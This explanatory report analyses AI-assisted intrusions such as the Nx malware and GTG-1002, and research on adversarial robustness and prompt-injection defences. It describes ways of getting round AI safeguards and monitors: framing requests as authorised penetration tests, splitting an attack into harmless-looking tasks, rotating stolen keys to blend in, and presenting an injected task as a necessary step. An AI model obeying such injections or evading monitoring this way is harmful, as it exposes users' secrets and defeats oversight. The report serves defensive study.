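GitGuardian suggests that many tools refused, but its figures don't show that 74% did. A missing list could also mean that the tool had no credit left, had the wrong login details or couldn't reach the files. If Wiz's refusal rate for Claude applied to all 366 computers, refusals would explain only about a third of the failures. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, refused about as often as Claude, and Gemini less often.

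A simple restriction worked about as well as refusal. Gemini's default settings confined it to its working folder, which defeated almost a quarter of the requests it received. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. Even when the tools complied, they often searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI tools added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files stolen with the tools' help, while over 2,000 secrets leaked in the first phase of the attack. Ordinary code must have collected most of the secrets.

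The attacker behind the Nx malware changed the wording of the request at least twice. One version described the search as an authorised penetration test, which is a simulated attack that a company orders on its own systems. Wiz found that this wording led to refusals, although GTG-1002 used much the same story successfully a few weeks later. GTG-1002's operators could build up a false identity and adjust their requests, whereas the malware sent a single prepared message to whatever tool it found.

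### Later reports of the practice

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says the company responded to incidents at more than 90 customers whose systems ran the malicious Nx code. CrowdStrike's website makes the stronger claim that attackers exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations, but many computers that ran the Nx code had no AI tool to exploit. The report also concludes that attackers had not widely adopted operations like GTG-1002's.

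Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* similarly found that attackers had not used malware that calls on a model for anything they couldn't have done without AI. In 2025, the Russian group Fancy Bear used LAMEHUG, malware that queried an online model for commands to collect files. CrowdStrike judged it no more effective than traditional malware.

Intruders who direct an agent themselves have made more progress. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one compromised computer to others. The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the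 increase.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found GTG-1002's way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Intruders no longer have to build the framework themselves, because programs such as PentAGI provide much of it free. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The 2026 report, unlike the 2025 one, includes indicators of compromise for several groups.

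The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that used prompt injection to steal credentials. The group planted instructions in a system that an AI company used for automated evaluations, and the system revealed the company's keys for several AI services. The group then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these succeeded, but the first theft is a much clearer criminal success than the injections found on public web pages.

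### A harmless request with a harmful purpose

An adversarial example disguises the input itself. Malware with a video game's text attached is still malware, so a detector that calls it harmless is wrong about the file. GTG-1002's operators could jailbreak the model without disguising a request in this way, because a hired tester and a spy may use exactly the same words to ask which services a server is running. The right response depends on whether the server's owner has agreed to the test, which can't be determined from the request.

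A model that sees only the text of a request responds the same way to identical requests, even when the users' purposes call for different responses, so it must be wrong for some of those users. Suppose that authorised testers send 9,900 copies of a request and intruders send 100. The model must either help the 100 intruders or turn away the 9,900 testers. More training on altered inputs can't solve this problem, because the input doesn't contain the user's purpose.

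Some jailbreaks are closer to adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues developed a search that adds an optimised string to an openly harmful request, and a better model could recognise the harm even with the string. Openly harmful requests often fail. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* reports that Claude Code refused when asked for a program to carry out hacking.

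Splitting up an attack also makes the usual definition of a jailbreak harder to apply. Anthropic calls GTG-1002's method jailbreaking, but if Claude would have done each task for a genuine tester, no single response broke a restriction. The harm came from combining the responses and using them against a company that hadn't agreed to a test.

Users can lie about their purpose, so a claim of authorisation is evidence only if authorised testers and intruders make it at different rates. If 60% of each group make it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim is worthless. If intruders make it more often, it should make the model more suspicious. This may be why the penetration-testing story worked badly in the Nx attack, since people who want a list of files on their own computer rarely have a reason to mention a penetration test.

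### Looking across requests and accounts

A filter that examines one request at a time can block an obvious order for ransomware but is poorly suited to an attack made of ordinary tasks. Suppose that one user in 1,001 is an intruder, so the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and that each task is 1.5 times as common among intruders as among other users. After one task, the odds are still only 1.5 to 1,000. If the tasks count as independent evidence, the odds after 20 of them are

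1.5²⁰ / 1,000 ≈ 3.3

or 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. No single task looks suspicious, but together they justify an investigation. If the intruder spreads the same tasks evenly over five accounts, each account reaches a probability of only about 0.5%. The developer therefore has to work out which accounts belong together.

Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic risk score that combines a user's activity on the Claude website, in Claude Code and through the API. It adds points for the threat the user appears to pose, the help the model gave and the actual or possible damage. Multiplying them instead would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet. The score ranks cases for attention and doesn't estimate the probability that an attack will succeed.

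Counting the suspicious techniques a user employs isn't enough to judge the risk they pose. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. Guru and colleagues say it stood out because its agent linked the stages of an attack and chose what to do next. Anthropic is developing signals for such behaviour, including long sequences of independent actions and the use of outside tools. Its most capable models now also have filters that immediately block clearly prohibited requests.

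An intruder and a genuine penetration tester carry out the same sequence of tasks, so looking at more requests still won't distinguish them. For riskier work that attackers and defenders both do, Anthropic therefore directs users through a verification programme for security professionals, which provides evidence about the user from outside the conversation. Verification can delay legitimate work, and a verified user could still test a system without its owner's permission.

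Stolen accounts weaken both approaches. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys to AI services, and rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Other campaigns are easier to notice. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes one that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes.

The Nx malware also used accounts with legitimate owners, so banning those accounts would have punished the victims. But it sent the same few messages from hundreds of computers within hours. A developer that compared requests across accounts could have noticed the repetition and blocked those messages without judging any one user's purpose.

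Developers can't monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. Wiz gives the example of PromptLock, experimental ransomware from an academic project. It used a local model and so avoided the checks an online service could have applied. Its creators could also have tuned the model to remove its tendency to refuse.

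## What adversarial robustness research measures and what intruders do

Developers often respond to an attack by retraining the model on examples of it. Adversarial robustness researchers test this and other defences by letting an attacker alter inputs within stated limits and measuring how often the model still gives the right answer. The resulting percentage is useful for comparing defences but can be a poor guide to whether someone will break in.

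### The standard robustness problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make a model's average loss small. The loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) is a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer *y* for the input *x*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the robust version as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

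Here *S* is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over all examples. For each example, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The developer then picks the parameters that minimize the average of these worst losses.

In research on images, *S* usually allows every pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. The toy malware detector from the first section gives 3 points for each suspicious import and 4 for each encrypted section, and the example file scored 10 points above the threshold. If the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the attacker's best option is to lower both features by ε, which lowers the score by 7ε. The file stays flagged unless ε is greater than 10/7, or about 1.43.

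The detector adds up weighted features, so anyone can calculate the worst change exactly. Most neural networks don't allow such a simple calculation, so the developer has to search for a bad change and hope there isn't a much worse one.

### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the model and improving it. Mądry and colleagues used the following procedure on images:

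1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the allowed set.
3. Compute how the loss would change with each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now changed by more than ε, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat step 3 several times.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
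6. Start again with a new batch, and attack the network as it is now.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent, which elShehaby and Matrawy also used against network intrusion detectors. The attack has to be strong, because when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images altered by a large change in a single step, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of images but did not resist the attack with repeated steps.

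They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

| Images | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% correct | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% correct | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, even the single-step attack reduced accuracy on the digits to 6.4%. The training improved this greatly, but the photograph classifier still got more than half of the attacked images wrong, and it made more mistakes on ordinary images than it did without the training. Robustness also required larger networks, and some small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

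To check that their search was finding nearly the worst changes, the researchers started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting losses were all similar, which suggests that other gradient-based searches wouldn't do much better, although the researchers acknowledge that theirs could have missed a few much worse changes. The protection also depends on the limit chosen for training. On the digits, accuracy fell sharply when attackers could make changes even slightly larger than that limit. Gmail's file-type model had the same weakness after adversarial training.

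### What a certified guarantee covers

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Certification instead calculates an upper limit on how much any allowed change could affect the model's output. If the answer would stay the same even at that limit, no allowed change can alter it.

The calculation in the first section provides such a guarantee for the toy detector. Evading the detector takes a change of 2 units, so any smaller change leaves the file flagged. For a large neural network, finding the exact ceiling usually takes too much computation, so researchers calculate a higher one instead. As a result, a model may resist every allowed change to an input even though no one can certify that it does.

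The guarantee applies to one model, one input and one set of changes. An attacker who deletes all three encrypted sections from the toy file makes a change of 3 units, which the certificate doesn't cover, and the detector then passes the file. A certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If a detector classifies a malware file as harmless, certification only guarantees that it will do the same for slightly altered copies.

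### Where an intrusion departs from the formula

A limit on the size of a change suits photographs better than program files, as the first section explained. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most attackers of deployed systems can't make tiny changes directly to a model's input, and that when they can, they have no reason to keep the changes tiny. They draw on their own attacks on machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which their organisation gave them full access.

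The attacks on Cylance and on face checks both made large changes to the input. Ashkenazy and Zini added megabytes of text to a file, and the fraudsters in Shanghai replaced the whole video. An attacker who emails an AI agent can likewise write almost any text, so the number of changed words hardly matters.

In the formula, *S* can be any set of allowed changes. For malware, it could contain every edit that leaves the program working. But nobody can list those edits or search them as efficiently as they can search pixel colours, and a certificate would have to cover all of them. Researchers limit changes to small distances partly because this makes the mathematics manageable.

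The formula also averages over examples, but an intruder can choose which example to use. Suppose a malware detector resists every alteration of 99 programs out of 100 and fails on the other one. Its average is excellent, but an attacker who finds that program will use it if it serves their purpose.

An intruder attacks a complete system. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model received data it was not designed to handle and behaved unpredictably. That behaviour could reveal information about the system and help an attacker find a better input.

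The rest of the system can also help the defender. Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, the researchers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so they recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

### One success in two hundred attempts

Suppose each attempt to mislead a model succeeds with a probability of 2%. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 succeeds is

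1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

or about 98%. A defence that stops 98% of attempts therefore gives almost no protection against someone who can make 200 of them at no cost.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets are much easier than others. If one agent in ten follows an injected instruction 20% of the time and the other nine never do, the average success rate is again 2%. But an attacker who makes 200 attempts on one randomly chosen agent has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because more attempts don't help against the nine that never follow the instruction.

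*PISmith* (2026) presents an automated attack that trains one language model to write prompt injections against another. Against GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded in 24% of cases with one attempt and 38% with ten. If the ten attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 94%, so the additional attempts mostly failed on the same tasks as the first.

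An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than a calculation that treats attempts as independent would predict. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's study tested one word at a time and kept the useful ones, so later messages were more likely to get through. A 2% success rate measured with fixed messages is therefore a poor guide to whether such an attacker's hundredth message will work.

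Attempts also cost something. If a system locks an account after five failures, a 2% success rate gives the attacker only a 9.6% chance per account. Or suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, which ends the attack. The probability that success comes first is

2 / (2 + 10) ≈ 17%

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Here the defender would gain more from noticing failed attempts than from a modest improvement in the model. Neither measure helps if the attacker can experiment elsewhere, as Aim's researchers did with Copilot.

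### Defences that failed against informed attackers

A test with weak attacks can make almost any defence look good. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made this clear by re-examining nine defences for image classifiers from papers that had just been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Those papers claimed robustness even against attackers who knew everything about the model, but offered no mathematical proof.

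Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. These defences hid the gradient but left the adversarial examples in place, as did the rounding in the phishing detectors that Roh and colleagues fooled. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. A brightness of 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros, and a slightly brighter pixel usually produced the same row.

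Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding when they computed the model's answer, but used a smooth approximation of it when they computed the gradient. Attacks using this gradient reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, compared with the 50% its designers had reported. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The combined model had been trained against a weak attack, so it resisted only weak attacks.

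Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had said it was computationally impossible for an attack to cover all the random choices. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack's average result over many random choices, the same method that MITRE's team used to make a face pattern work at different angles. Accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

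They defeated six of the defences completely and one partially, within each paper's limits on changes to the input. They could not refute the claims for the other two, both of which used adversarial training. Those claims were also modest, as one model kept 47% accuracy under attack and the other 15%.

The study helped clarify that a fair test requires the designers to finish the defence before anyone designs the adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a faulty test. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, or an attacker who knows nothing about the model does better than one who knows everything, the gradient attack isn't working properly. Designers who see such results should repair the attack before they claim the defence is strong.

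Testing can disprove a claim of robustness with one successful attack, but it can't prove the claim, because the next attack might work however many have failed.

### The same test applied to language models

Seven years later, defences for language models had a similar problem. Designers commonly tested them on fixed sets of old jailbreaks and injections, or with general-purpose attacks not designed around the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Carlini had also worked on the 2018 study.

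Most of the automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed several candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best ones to write new candidates. One version trained a language model to write better attacks. Another kept a pool of attacks and had a language model vary them. A third used gradients, which the researchers found unreliable for text. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences by hand.

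| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats trusted text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
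| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Compares the agent's actions with a second, disguised run | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Checks whether a document disrupts a hidden test task | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, only 2% of a fixed set of injections had succeeded against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues also used to test CaMeL.

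One successful approach presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Khan's issue title for Cline used the same idea. Reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the attacker's step seems necessary to fulfil that request. Many successful injections were also hard for detectors to catch because they looked like ordinary office instructions, the same problem Microsoft's classifier had with EchoLeak.

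These percentages mostly show whether an attack eventually succeeded after a search with plenty of computing power, not the chance that one email will work. For the detectors, the researchers also gave the attack program each detector's confidence score, which an outsider writing to a company normally wouldn't see. They warn against comparing one defence's figure with another's because they followed the test procedures of the original papers.

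The competition was more realistic, because the participants wrote their attacks by hand and had limited information about the target. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. A single attacker would do worse than all 500 participants together, but anyone can reuse a message that one of them found.

Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, because they are easy to install and they stop careless attackers. Their results aren't evidence against systems such as CaMeL, because none of the 12 defences they tested works by limiting what a misled agent is allowed to do.

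### How well current models resist injection

Some developers now publish estimates that account for repeated attempts, such as the Anthropic figures that Hamsen and colleagues cited after the attack on Datadog. Those figures and PISmith's result for GPT-5-nano come from different attackers and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also don't cover the strongest models of autumn 2026. They do show that refusal alone can be a poor defense even when a model resists most single injections.

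Developers try to lower these rates with a form of adversarial training. They run an automated attacker against their model, collect the injections that work, and train the model to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection gives a stronger defence by comparing PISmith with another automated attacker, RL-Hammer.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that the training hadn't included. Two of these attacks kept rewriting their injections for about 250 attempts per task.

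They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two training methods. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it tries the user's task and earns a reward if it finishes without carrying out the attacker's. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model.

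| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 | 5 |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, but only one of these differences is large. The others amount to one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of quantity. The experiment supports the claim that more attack data doesn't guarantee a better defence. It doesn't show that more data usually makes a defence worse, particularly since the two collections came from different tools.

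According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them when Qwen3-4B had no protection. The percentages would probably be lower on a random selection of tasks.

He and colleagues suspect that the automated attackers found a few tricks and repeated them in different words. Both tools have measures to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. Mądry and colleagues had seen something similar with images, when networks trained on single-step attacks failed against stronger ones.

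To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. A second model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B, the grade stopped rising at about 0.2. This fits the explanation, but the researchers hadn't checked the grades against human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

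Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the automated attacker an extra reward for a working injection that uses a new strategy. The reward is

success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 or 0, and "explained" is the grade for how well known strategies account for the injection. If an injection fails, the reward is zero, so the attacker gains nothing from writing novel nonsense. If it works but known strategies explain 90% of it, the reward is only 0.1. On Qwen3-4B, attacks found this way raised the grade for unfamiliar attacks to about 0.6.

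After the three tested models were trained with PIPETTE, the persistent attacks hijacked between zero and four of the 40 tasks on each model. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and a small model wrote the attacks. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker with more attempts might hijack more tasks.

A low attack success rate also doesn't show that an agent can still do its job. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. Some hardened agents learn to stop whenever a document looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE avoided this on Qwen3-4B, which completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training and 65% after. Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how well the agent resisted hundreds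 of attempts, and how often it still completed its tasks.

### Whether worst-case tests are relevant

Researchers have disagreed for years about how much these tests matter outside the laboratory. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that papers on small perturbations used to justify their work. According to a summary by Evtimov and colleagues, the critique found no realistic scenario in which an attacker needed a change too small to notice, and many scenarios in which a simpler attack would work. The criminals' phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues later collected fit this critique.

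In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access. About half of the respondents had models in production. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both submit inputs and inspect the model, which a typical white-box evasion attack requires. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't require seeing the model's parameters.

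The number of queries matters too. The survey compared respondents' answers with the requirements of 11 published black-box attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries.

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | About 16% |
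| No answer | 19.1% |

Most of the surveyed systems allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100, enough for some published attacks. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much access, but that every type of attack they considered is possible against some real systems.

The survey took place in 2023 and did not seek out people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. An agent that handles a company's email or bug reports has to take in text from strangers. Its owner can hide the model's parameters and limit queries from any one person, but can't block strangers' text without giving up the service.

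Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models. They estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary training. A company can instead require users to register before they query the model, retrain it every few months so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its decisions. To prevent poisoning, it can attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, which would reveal later tampering. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products, because these attract attackers with more resources or more to gain.

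Their advice depends on what an attack costs the victim. The simple rule given earlier for the Cylance case assumed that all errors cost the same and that the robust model was as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. Without those assumptions, switching to a robust model pays when

*z* < *r* × *p* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *p*)

where *z* is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, *r* is the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *s* is the share of attacks that still succeed against the robust model. The rule's other simplifications stay the same.

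If a malware detector had the same results as the CIFAR-10 classifier, adversarial training would lower its accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and 54.2% of attacks would still succeed. If 1% of inputs were attacks, adversarial training would reduce total harm when a successful attack did more than about 17 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A ransomware infection could easily do more harm than 17 false alarms, so the robust model looks worthwhile.

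But this calculation assumes that the intruder tries only once. If an intruder can send a second, unrelated file after the first fails, the chance that at least one gets past the robust model rises from 54% to 79%. The company then loses accuracy every day for a protection that an intruder can weaken by trying again. Robust training is worth more when the system also limits or detects repeated attempts.

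Researchers who run worst-case tests reply that it is dangerous to wait for criminals to demonstrate a weakness. Nasr and colleagues argue that without strong public tests, companies will deploy defences that only appear to work, and that researchers should expose weaknesses before real adversaries exploit them. The study of Gmail's file-type model is an example, since Google deployed a new defence although nobody had reported a criminal attack. Raff and colleagues also defend such research, partly because it shows what models have actually learned.

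Robustness research and computer security treat an attacker's time and expense differently. Athalye and colleagues write that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day on rented computers. Evtimov and colleagues write that security usually aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth, because perfect protection is rarely possible.

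Both positions are reasonable, but for different kinds of defence. Some defences only increase the computing time needed to find an attack. That search often has to be done only once, as with the optimised logo in the phishing example, so these defences lose most of their value once somebody has finished it. Defences that make the attacker register a new account, buy another stolen identity or risk discovery at every attempt keep their value even after the method is public.

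The objection that real attackers don't compute gradients is weaker against tests of prompt injection than against tests on images. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people beat the automated search with messages in ordinary language. An intruder can write such messages without a copy of the model or any training in mathematics.
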